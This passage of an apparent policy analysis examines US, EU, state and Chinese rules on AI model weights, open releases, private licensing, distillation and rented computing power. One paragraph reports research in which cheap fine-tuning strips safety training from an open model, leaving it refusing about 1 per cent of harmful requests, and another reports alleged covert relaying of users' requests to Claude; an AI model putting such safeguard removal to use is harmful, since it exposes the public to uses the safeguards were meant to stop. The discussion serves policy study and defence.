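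A letter is also harder to challenge in court than a published rule. The 2018 statute exempts BIS from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, so a plaintiff challenging either one generally has to argue that the bureau exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. But a rule has a public text and a statement of reasons, and it usually lasts long enough for a court to hear the case.

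Published thresholds, like compute thresholds elsewhere, go out of date and are a poor guide to what a particular model can do. BIS could combine the two approaches. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary list entry in category 0Y521, which BIS keeps for items it has newly decided to control. The entry would describe the technical features that worried the government, and every developer could compare its own models with them. BIS would need to identify those features, and it is not clear that it could have done so in June.

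Rozenshtein thinks Congress should write the standards and the procedure. Anthropic takes a similar position, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

### Congress, the courts and BIS since June

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington. Its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, and the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. It asked the court to set the order aside, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority. Anthropic did not join the suit. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so there was little left for a judge to block. Courts often dismiss such cases as moot, though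 they make exceptions where the government could easily repeat what it did. Legion's founder worried about a repeat and asked what would stop officials from doing the same to a company like OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

OpenAI had limited a release without any known order. On 26 June it offered GPT-5.6 first to a short list of partners that the government had approved, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for this, under which developers may show the government a model up to 30 days before release. R Street Institute says the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, and regards the action against Anthropic as mandatory licensing by other means.

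Kessler's testimony in July partly supports that reading. A congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that developers were now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting models whose makers ignore the voluntary arrangement, according to S&P Global. He also said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A developer that believes him has good reason to cooperate, whether or not the letters would be upheld in court.

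The Remote Access Security Act had still not become law in November, when BIS published its rule on remote access to chips and removed the entry for model weights from the control list. Unlike the June order, the rule has a numerical threshold, a public text and a 60-day comment period. BIS also kept the power to act by letter where it sees a risk that particular chips will end up in a restricted data centre (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

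WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for every part of the November rule, but the rule has a stronger legal basis than the June order. The licence requirement applies to hardware shipped abroad or transferred there. When a foreign customer uses a model hosted in the United States, there is no such shipment. The Remote Access Security Act would help BIS with that problem if passed, but BIS would still have to show that the hosted model is an item and decide which models and customers need a licence.

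## Do open-weight releases fall outside the rules?

US export regulations do not apply to published model weights, so they regulate a developer that posts its weights online less than one that sells access to a hosted model, even though the first gives the public more. The EU exempts open models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk, while California, New York and Illinois treat an open release much like any other. China, whose companies publish many of the strongest open models, has proposed requiring licenses to export the most advanced ones.

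### When are weights "published"?

The US exclusion is in section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online eCFR, defines unclassified technology or software as "published" once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The examples include public libraries, open conferences, subscriptions that anyone may buy and websites open to the public. Stony Brook University's guide to the export rules, *Publicly Available Information*, also lists unrestricted public websites. Weights that anyone can download from such a site should therefore qualify, whether they count as technology or software.

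Neither the control list nor the controls on end users and end uses apply to published weights. A US laboratory would need a licence to send unpublished weights to Zhipu, a Chinese developer on the Entity List, but Zhipu needs no permission to download a published American model. An American who helped a foreign military-intelligence service run that model could still break the law, because the controls on such help apply regardless of the item involved.

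The exclusion has two exceptions. The regulations still cover some published encryption software, as well as certain files for making guns if they are posted online and ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool. Like those gun files, model weights can fairly be described as files that a machine can use directly, so BIS could try to write a similar exception for them.

### Gated downloads and restrictive licences

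Many developers attach conditions to an open release. Section 734.7 is about whether people may pass the material on, and does not mention how they may use it. Weights released under a licence that forbids commercial use but lets anyone share copies therefore probably still count as published.

A ban on sharing is harder to reconcile with the text. Read literally, "without restrictions" would exclude almost anything under copyright. But the section's own examples include libraries and paid subscriptions, even though most publishers of books and journals forbid copying. A more sensible reading is that only restrictions that keep information within a chosen group, as a confidentiality agreement does, are disqualifying.

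The same reasoning applies to gated downloads. If a website asks for a name and an email address and then admits everyone, it resembles a subscription open to any individual. If staff approve or reject each applicant, the public does not have access. Meta released its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, under a non-commercial licence, and somebody posted the weights online within about a week. Section 734.7 does not specify who must publish, so a leak might end BIS's jurisdiction over a file even if the leaker broke the law.

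Whether a model still counts as published when its licence restricts some users depends on how much of the public is excluded. Meta's later Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which affects a handful of firms and leaves the public free to download the model. A developer that allowed only citizens of allied countries to download its model would have a much weaker claim to have published it. Restricting access to keep the model from adversaries would bring the weights back under the regulations, while releasing them to everyone would keep them exempt.

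Charging for a download is less of a problem than it used to be. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) included official guidance that sellers needed no licence for publicly available software if they charged no more than it cost to produce and distribute. The current text has no such limit and mentions subscriptions that people "purchase".

Developers also share weights that are not yet public with chip makers and hosting companies shortly before a release, so that the model runs properly on the first day. Section 734.7 protects material that an author submits for publication to reviewers, co-authors or researchers doing fundamental research, but a commercial partner does not obviously fit any of these groups. This gap rarely matters now that closed weights seldom need a licence.

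### Why BIS spared open models in 2025

ECCN 4E091, the control on closed weights that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced, used the same definition of "published". BIS said that excluding published weights was consistent with its general practice. It also justified the exclusion by its assessment that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, partly because open developers had used less computing power and partly because closed developers had better algorithms, which they kept secret.

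Given that gap, BIS judged that the benefits of publishing weights "currently outweigh the risks". It cited benefits to small research groups that study model safety and defences against cyberattacks, and to small companies with expertise that the leading developers lack, such as the makers of many of the best translation applications.

The government called this judgement provisional and promised to keep monitoring the risks. BIS controlled closed weights partly because safeguards are easy to remove and copies can spread. Both reasons apply at least as well to open weights, so the distinction depended on open models staying weaker.

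4E091 also did not apply if a company trained published weights further and kept the result closed, as long as the extra training stayed within an allowance. The allowance was the higher of 2 × 10²⁵ operations and 25 per cent of the operations needed to match the best published model. The percentage gave the higher figure once matching that model took more than 8 × 10²⁵ operations. If it took 2 × 10²⁶, a company could add up to 5 × 10²⁵ without its version becoming controlled.

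The companion provision exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, so it also depended on how strong that open model was. BIS expected the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy to help judge that model's strength.

Neither allowance mattered much at first. Training Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of the time, took less than half of the 10²⁶ operations at which entry 4E091 began to apply. The rule that Morrison Foerster describes removed 4E091 in November 2026, along with both allowances. The general exclusion for published software and technology still applies because it does not depend on that entry.

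### What the EU exempts

The EU's AI Act still covers providers of free and open-source general-purpose models but exempts them from some duties. They need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and providers based outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. According to the Act's recitals, an open release makes a model fairly transparent but does not necessarily reveal much about the data used to train it.

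To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must let people obtain, use, modify and distribute the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpret these conditions strictly. A licence cannot limit use to research, forbid redistribution or require large companies to get a separate licence. It can require users to credit the developer or to pass the model on under similar terms, and the guidelines leave some room for narrow safety restrictions.

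The provider also cannot charge for the model. The Commission counts indirect payment too, for example when people can get the model only through a website that shows them advertising. The provider may sell optional support if the model is fully usable without it.

The US and EU tests produce different results for several common kinds of release. The US entries in the table are interpretations of section 734.7, because BIS does not appear to have published a ruling on any model licence.

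| Type of release | "Published" in US export law? | Free and open-source under the EU guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| Free download, permissive licence | Yes | Yes |
| Free download, no commercial use | Probably | No |
| Free download, very large companies need permission | Probably | No |
| Paid download, open to anyone | Probably | No |
| Weights only for researchers whom staff approve | No | No |

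The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the EU presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider then owes the full set of duties, whatever the model's licence. According to a recital on notifying the Commission, early attention to open models is important because the measures needed to comply may be harder to carry out after release. A company can't correct copies on other people's machines when a new danger appears, as it could with a hosted model, so most of the useful work has to come before release.

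### Open weights in California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws have no comparable open-source exemption. Under California's SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to third parties to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing the model's weights. Anyone who publishes the weights of a frontier model must therefore issue a transparency report, and a large frontier developer must also follow its safety framework. New York and Illinois regulate open releases in broadly the same way.

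In practice, however, the duties work differently for open-weight models. California requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they secure "unreleased" weights, so this requirement stops applying to weights once they are public. SB 53 also counts some thefts of weights as reportable incidents, but weights that anyone can download freely can't be stolen. Other incidents become harder to report because the publisher of an open model may learn of an attack only from the news, if at all, whereas the operator of a hosted model can look for signs of misuse in its own records.

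Many open models probably stay outside the state laws because of their training compute. Take a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion weights that uses 60 billion of them on each token, trained on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (6 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is just over the EU's threshold for systemic risk but only about a ninth of the states' threshold of 10²⁶. The model's developer would lose the European exemption but have no obligations under the three American laws.

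### Should open releases be exempt?

Researchers outside the large companies rely on open weights to study a model's internal workings, retrain it, and repeat one another's experiments on a version that nobody can withdraw. A hosted model allows little of this, and its owner can change it or switch it off, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. Developers could give trusted researchers private access to closed models, which would help with some projects, but each developer would then choose who examines its product and might exclude its critics.

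Open weights also increase competition. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, any company with servers can offer an open model to customers, so prices fall towards the cost of computing. This is a good argument for having open models, but a weaker one for exempting them from checks. The institute itself proposes that laboratories publish capable models on a predictable schedule once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. In return, the laboratories would get antitrust protection when they cooperate on security.

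In the United States, a licence requirement for publishing weights would also raise a free-speech problem. In the 1990s the government required licences to export encryption software, including by posting it online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that this was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its export rules and the court never decided it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

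The precedents fit weights only loosely. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody can read a file of weights that way. Courts have also let the government regulate what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, even though it accepted that the program was speech. A licensing rule for open weights might survive a challenge, but BIS could not count on it. The same doubt would apply if BIS used an "is informed" letter to tell a developer not to upload weights it still held privately.

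The main argument against an exemption is that a release cannot be undone. Supporters of open models reply that regulators should look at marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. If a comparable model is already public, another adds little risk. This reply is convincing for a model that follows others, but not for the first open model to acquire a dangerous ability. It would also allow a series of releases that each add little risk but could together add a lot.

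Anyone with the weights can also train a model to drop its safeguards. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did this with one processor and less than $200 per model. Their version of the 70-billion-weight model refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests on two tests.

Developers may be able to prevent some of this by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that attackers have less to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training. However, they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, and it is uncertain how well the method works on much larger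 models or on skills such as hacking, which overlap with ordinary programming.

Finally, an open release has no buyer to screen. Hardware suppliers could check their customers instead, as in DNA synthesis, but the hardware needed is small by export-control standards. Compressed to half a byte per weight, a model with 2 trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes and would fit on eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. That is about 1 per cent of the threshold of roughly 750 chips in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

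Together, these arguments support lighter rules for models less capable than those already public, and pre-release checks on models that would be the first of their kind. Current US policy provides for little such checking.

### American policy in 2026

The White House has left American open models out of its voluntary testing programme. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, the day after officials presented the plan to technology companies on 4 August. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua based on American reports, the government would test only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities on benchmarks before their release. Open models could face review later if their capabilities increased sharply.

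An exemption may help American open models compete with Chinese ones, but it makes little sense as a safety measure, because testing before release matters most when the developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards. Review after a leap in capability would be useful only if officials learned of it before the developer published the weights.

The US government has otherwise done little to help or hinder American open models. The White House's August list of 15 technologies critical to national security does not include open-weight AI, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026).

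Officials worry more about Chinese models. American companies use them because they are cheap and good enough for many tasks. Airbnb, for example, has used Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, describes a proposal to make companies disclose such use on their websites. It was unclear how much support the idea had, and the government had not restricted the models themselves. Airbnb said it ran its few Chinese models only through approved US-based providers. That may protect its customers' data, but it doesn't limit who else can download the models.

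### China's draft controls

China's government has long wanted both open models and control over them. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi Jinping, in a speech in July 2026, called for encouraging open source and, a little later, for ensuring "security and controllability". By then the authorities had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

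On 16 October the government published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of export restrictions, including the weights and source code of certain models. The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* lists three tests: training with 10²⁶ operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on certain assessments. Reports differ on how these tests relate to another criterion, training on "important data" (data whose leak could harm national security or public safety). The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* presents the size and ranking tests as additional conditions for models trained on such data. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, treats the technical thresholds as separate grounds for control.

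The tests are also unclear. The draft does not identify the rankings, and the law firm Han Kun has asked how regulators would measure a model that activates only some of its components for each task. The hypothetical model described earlier would meet the size test if regulators counted all 2 trillion of its weights, but not if they counted only the 60 billion it uses at a time. It would be far below the compute threshold either way.

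The draft would not apply to open-source technology that is already public, so models already online would be exempt. A new release above the thresholds could still need a licence, though the government has promised streamlined procedures, such as automatic licensing, for exports involving open-source AI. Even an automatic licence would matter, because a government can withdraw it far more easily than it can recall a published file. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not stopping the flow of open models now but "is making clear that it can".

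In the worst case, developers might have to maintain separate domestic and overseas versions of the same downloadable model, according to a person cited by The Standard. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites and APIs, so Beijing would control where the weights go but leave access to the models largely unrestricted, as BIS did in 2025. The consultation closed on 15 November, and a source familiar with the discussions expected the government to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

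### How far behind are open models?

A control on closed weights is less useful if an equally good open model appears soon afterwards. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models take about four months to match the performance of the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the delay at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

These figures probably understate the lead of the top closed laboratories. Developers can tune models for popular benchmarks, so an open model may be further behind in everyday work than it is on those tests. Outside estimates also tend to compare released models, and a laboratory may use a stronger one internally for months. The best open model could trail that private model by considerably more than four months, which makes unreleased weights the ones most worth protecting.

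With a four-month lag between closed and open models, 4E091 would have controlled a released model only briefly. If a company had finished a closed model in January and an open model had matched it in May, BIS would then have stopped controlling the closed one under the companion provision. A 1995 executive order gives agencies 90 days to resolve a licence application or refer it to the president. A foreign customer whose application took that long would have received the weights about a month before a free substitute appeared.

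A delay can still be valuable. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, four months may give the makers of widely used programs time to repair many of them. The newest closed models would also always need a licence, even as older ones stopped needing one. But a licence requirement could not permanently deny a capability to anyone able to wait, including the terrorist group in BIS's example.

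The lag could change quickly because it depends on what a small number of companies decide to publish. Chinese developers supply many of the best open models, so the lag would grow if Beijing began refusing licences for new releases. US controls on closed weights would then protect those weights for longer. Restricting American open models would have a smaller effect, because developers elsewhere could keep publishing theirs.

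## What rules apply when weights are sold, licensed or modified?

A developer can also give a copy of its weights to one chosen company without publishing them. Hardly any law requires the developer to check the recipient, so nearly every such transfer is like a private gun sale with no required background check.

### How often do weights change hands privately?

Developers of the most capable closed models transfer them mainly to cloud companies' machines. Amazon says in its documentation for Bedrock, a service that rents out access to models, that it copies each developer's model into accounts that Amazon runs and the developer cannot enter. Bedrock offers Anthropic's Claude models, so Amazon holds working copies of them. Microsoft has a broader arrangement with OpenAI, which agreed in October 2025 to give Microsoft rights to its models until 2032.

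Some customers run a model on their own premises. Since 2025 Google has offered Gemini on servers in a customer's own building, cut off from the internet if necessary. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The French developer Mistral lets companies run Mistral Medium 3, whose weights it has not published, on as few as four processors. Customers who have the machine cannot always copy the weights, because a developer can encrypt them and lock down the hardware.

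Weights also change hands when companies are sold. Databricks bought MosaicML, a start-up that trained its own language models, for about $1.3 billion in 2023, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. In March 2024 Microsoft instead hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to its models. Inflection had said that one of these models, Inflection-2, took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the threshold for the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

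At least one private transfer has ended in a leak, even though the developer chose the customer itself. In January 2024 an unfamiliar model called Miqu appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The damage was probably small, because it was an old model that Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

Nobody publishes figures on how many companies hold privately licensed weights, what they pay or whether their contracts allow resale. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judged that the most advanced closed weights were "closely held by their developers". It expected its whole package of chip and model controls to bring in about 800 extra submissions, but gave no separate figure for weights. Since it never enforced the package, there are no licence applications to count. Transfers within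 a corporate group are even harder to track, because they need no sale and sometimes no contract. The public evidence suggests that developers rarely sell the weights of their best models to outsiders other than cloud companies, but commonly license the weights of lesser models.

### A licence at home, then a resale

Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco has trained a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and licenses the weights to an insurer in Ohio. The weights stay in the country, so the laboratory exports nothing. The insurer's foreign staff may work with them because ordinary closed weights need no licence, even if such access counts as a deemed export. The laboratory may not deal with anyone whose property the Treasury has blocked, so in practice it will check the insurer's name against the sanctions list. It has no other routine reason under federal law to check the buyer.

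California's SB 53 counts the licence as a deployment, so the laboratory must publish a transparency report if the model is new or substantially modified. If the laboratory already offers the same model through an API, the licence probably requires nothing more. The report must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, but the laboratory does not have to check whether the insurer will respect those restrictions or can keep the weights secure.

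A year later the insurer sells a copy to a marketing company in Texas. Because the insurer did not train the model, it is not a frontier developer in California, New York or Illinois. It has no duty to ask why the marketing company wants the weights, and the marketing company has no duty to ask where they came from. Gun law has a test for when a habitual reseller becomes a dealer and must run checks, but no such test would apply to someone who resold model weights every week.

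The first contract is the main restraint on resale. Most laboratories would forbid the insurer to pass the weights on, and could sue it for breach. The marketing company did not sign that contract, so a claim against it is harder. Trade-secret law helps if the company knew, or should have known, that the insurer was breaking a confidence. Copyright may not help, because it protects human authorship and courts have not settled whether weights contain any. All these remedies depend on the laboratory finding out about the resale. The laboratory may also decide not to sue, or allow the resale for a fee, and no safety agency has a say in either decision.

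If the second buyer were abroad, the insurer would be the exporter and, like the laboratory, would be subject to the few export controls that still apply to closed weights. But an insurer in Ohio is much less likely than the laboratory to know that these controls exist.

### When a foreign buyer takes the company

If a Japanese group buys the laboratory itself, the weights may stay on the same servers, but the new owner decides what happens to them. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a panel of agencies led by the Treasury, can review any deal that would give a foreign person control of an American business, and the president can block it. In such a review the government does check the recipient, including who owns it, how it has handled sensitive technology before and what ties it has to other countries.

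Buyers and sellers can usually choose whether to notify the committee, but they must notify it in two main situations. One is when an investor with substantial foreign-government ownership takes a large stake in certain sensitive businesses. The other is when the American company makes "critical technologies" that it would need a licence to export to the buyer.

The committee's rules define critical technologies largely by reference to the export lists, and they include items that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls for reasons of regional stability. 4E091, the BIS entry for closed model weights, was one of these items. As written, the rules would therefore have required the Japanese group to notify the committee in 2025 before buying a company that had developed weights above the threshold. Japan's status as a partner country would not have changed this, because the committee's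 rules disregard most licence exceptions. When BIS deleted the entry in November 2026, it also removed this reason for compulsory notice.

The change probably matters little for a leading laboratory. The committee can open a case on its own initiative, even after a deal has closed. The Chinese company ByteDance bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017 without notifying the committee, and in 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up the American business that had grown out of the purchase. Few buyers would risk billions of dollars in the hope that the committee wouldn't notice. A small company with a strong specialised model is more likely to escape attention.

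The committee's jurisdiction leaves a wider gap because it covers purchases of businesses. If the Japanese group wants only the model, it can take a non-exclusive licence without acquiring the company's shares, staff or offices. A copy of a file is unlikely to count as an American business, so the committee probably could not review the deal. The committee might be able to review it if the group also hired most of the staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection. Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that the Inflection deal amounted to a merger, but then cleared it.

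British investment screening covers licences of know-how. In July 2022 the government used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. Covering licences seems to suit model weights better than the American approach does, because a buyer that gets a copy of the weights has most of what it would gain by owning the developer.

If the acquisition goes ahead, sending the weights to Tokyo is an export, but it usually needs no licence. CFIUS can make its approval conditional on keeping the weights in the United States. New York and Illinois will require a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement. The purchase can also add safety duties, because the states count affiliates' revenue towards their $500 million threshold. A start-up with $30 million in revenue can therefore exceed the threshold by joining a large group.

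### When a European firm modifies and sells a model

In the fourth case, a German software company fine-tunes an open-weight model on engineering documents and sells the result to a single manufacturer in France. The original model required 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. "Placing on the market" is the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, with or without payment. A recital mentions physical copies as well as downloads and APIs, so delivering a drive to one customer can count, even without a public release.

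The harder question is whether the German company has developed a model or only adjusted somebody else's. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission gave an indicative test: a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than one third of the compute used to train the original. For this model:

(3 × 10²⁵) ÷ 3 = 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose the model has 400 billion weights and uses all of them on each token. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the company would reach that limit after about 4.2 trillion tokens of further training.

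| Further training | FLOP | Share of original compute | Does the company become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 0.008% | No |
| 1 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8% | No |
| 5 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Yes |

A set of engineering documents is probably closer to the first row than the third. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $14 million if an hour on an H100 chip costs $2. The Commission expected few current modifications to meet the test.

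If a company does not know how much compute went into the original model and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10²⁵ if the original poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not. The German company's limit would then fall from 10²⁵ to about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so it has a reason to ask the original developer for the figure.

A company that crosses the limit has documentation and copyright duties only for its modification, including any new training data. If the model has systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and deal with the risks of its own version.

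The one-third test is reasonably good at finding companies that have done something close to building a new model. It is much worse at finding dangerous changes, because removing the safeguards from a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model cost less than $200. The test can also miss large changes made by several companies in turn. If three companies each added 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the German company's starting model, total compute would rise from 3 × 10²⁵ to 5.7 × 10²⁵, but each would have used less than a third of the compute that had gone into the version it received.

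Nobody has to check the French manufacturer. The German company has duties under the rules for general-purpose models only if it exceeds the one-third limit. It must then give its customers documents, but it has no express duty to ask them questions. It might still choose to vet them if the model poses systemic risk.

In 4E091, BIS based its allowance for closed models built on open ones on the compute needed to match the best published model, not on the compute used for the model being modified. Suppose the best open model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and would take the same to match. A company could have added a quarter of that, or 3 × 10²⁵, to the model without the entry covering the result. If it had added 3.5 × 10²⁵ and kept the weights closed, it would have needed a licence or an exception to export them, but under the European test it can add up to 4 × 10²⁵ before becoming a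 provider. A company that fine-tuned a closed model had no such allowance, because the entry counted fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ total.

### Do safety duties follow the weights?

4E091 controlled weights regardless of who held them, so anyone who exported covered weights, including a customer or a reseller, needed a licence or an exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) specified that foreign-made weights stayed covered even after quantisation, a way of compressing them. BIS has taken the same approach to chips in its November 2026 rule on remote access. Morrison Foerster explains that the chip control can apply to a later transfer even if the current holder had no part in the original sale.

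The state safety laws instead place duties on the developer. SB 53 applies to a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model, so the San Francisco laboratory keeps its duties after licensing the weights and the Ohio insurer acquires none. This works well enough for testing and describing the model, which the laboratory is best placed to do, but badly for reporting incidents. If thieves take the weights from the insurer and somebody is injured as a result, the laboratory must report the incident to California within 15 days of discovering it. The insurer, which would probably know first, has no duty under SB 53 to tell the state or the laboratory.

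New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, moved the developer's duties to a buyer who acquired all the intellectual property in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, provided that the seller kept none. That clause would not have affected ordinary licences, because a licensor keeps its rights, but it would have covered the sale of a failed company's assets. The amended law instead defines a developer by who trained the model. In California, someone who buys a bankrupt developer's weights has not trained the model, and the developer may soon cease to exist, so nobody would owe the duties unless a court treated the buyer as the developer's successor.

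The EU's approach falls between the two. The original provider remains responsible for its model, and a company that modifies the model heavily becomes responsible for the new version. A company that resells an unmodified copy generally does not become a provider, because somebody else has already placed the model on the market. Under the guidelines, however, if a developer has clearly kept its model out of the EU and another company builds it into a product sold there, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider.

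### Distillation

Distillation lets a company acquire some of a model's abilities without receiving any weights. In 2026 the most prominent accusations of unauthorised distillation concerned Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models.

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to the three companies, including more than 3.4 million to Moonshot, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. On 16 July, Moonshot presented Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that came close to the best American models on several benchmarks. Within a week, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5 through large-scale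 distillation, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Kratsios said that distillation was a legitimate way to make smaller, more efficient models, but objected to using it covertly to take proprietary technology.

In September, Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had passed requests from Kimi's users to Claude without telling the users, presented the answers as Kimi's own and later used them for training. According to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, which relies on a Bloomberg report, one recorded case involved almost 300,000 requests.

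According to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026), the Chinese government rejected the July accusation and insisted that the country's AI industry had progressed independently. Its commerce ministry has said such accusations have no basis in fact or law, and has threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese AI companies.

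The public evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. K3 could have picked up that habit from Claude's answers to Moonshot or from the many conversations with Claude that people have posted online. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence for the White House's claim, and some drew attention to K3's own technical innovations. Anthropic's figures come from its own records, which outsiders cannot check.

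Because of the June shutdown, the public had access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks before K3 appeared. That left little time for Fable 5 to shape a model of K3's size, though a developer could still have used its answers in the last stages of training. The exchanges that Anthropic reported in February must have involved earlier Claude models. There were enough of them to be useful, more than four times the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune its 32-billion-weight model in 2025. But the count does not show how much Moonshot trained on or how much they improved K3.

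If the allegations are true, Moonshot broke Anthropic's terms of service, which forbid customers to build competing models from Claude's answers, but Anthropic would have trouble enforcing those terms in Beijing. The licensing and safety rules offer little other recourse. An ordinary answer from a hosted model is hard to treat as a controlled export, and the EU's one-third test does not apply because Moonshot did not modify Claude's weights. The White House also alleged that Moonshot had bought restricted Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand. Those allegations are much closer to what export law regulates. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Thailand to the countries where advanced chips need a licence.

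Moonshot had promised to publish K3's full weights on 27 July. Anyone who downloads a published model, including people Anthropic would have refused as customers, gets whatever the model has learned from Claude.

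## Does renting computing power need a licence?

A company that rents AI chips in someone else's data centre does not normally apply for a US licence itself. But since 19 November 2026, whoever supplies the chips or runs the data centre may need one if the customer belongs to a group from China or another arms-embargoed country and rents a large amount of computing power. Before that, most cloud companies thought such rentals were legal, largely because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told them so.

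### Why renting was not an export

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion, a formal answer to a question about the rules, on early forms of cloud computing. BIS concluded that the export regulations did not cover providing computational capacity as a service, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale). The customer sends data to the provider's machine and gets results back, but the machine itself is not moved.

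BIS repeated this position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It also did not treat letting a foreigner use software on American servers over the internet as an export if the person could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

The guidance mattered much more after October 2022, when BIS began restricting sales of advanced chips to China. BIS was worried about what Chinese companies could do with the computing power, but its rules covered only the hardware. A year later it tightened them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). One of the new controls applied to overseas subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this control was still in force, according to Crowell & Moring's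 *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). A Chinese group therefore needed a licence to buy H100s for its Singapore office, but the office could apparently rent them from a nearby data centre without one.

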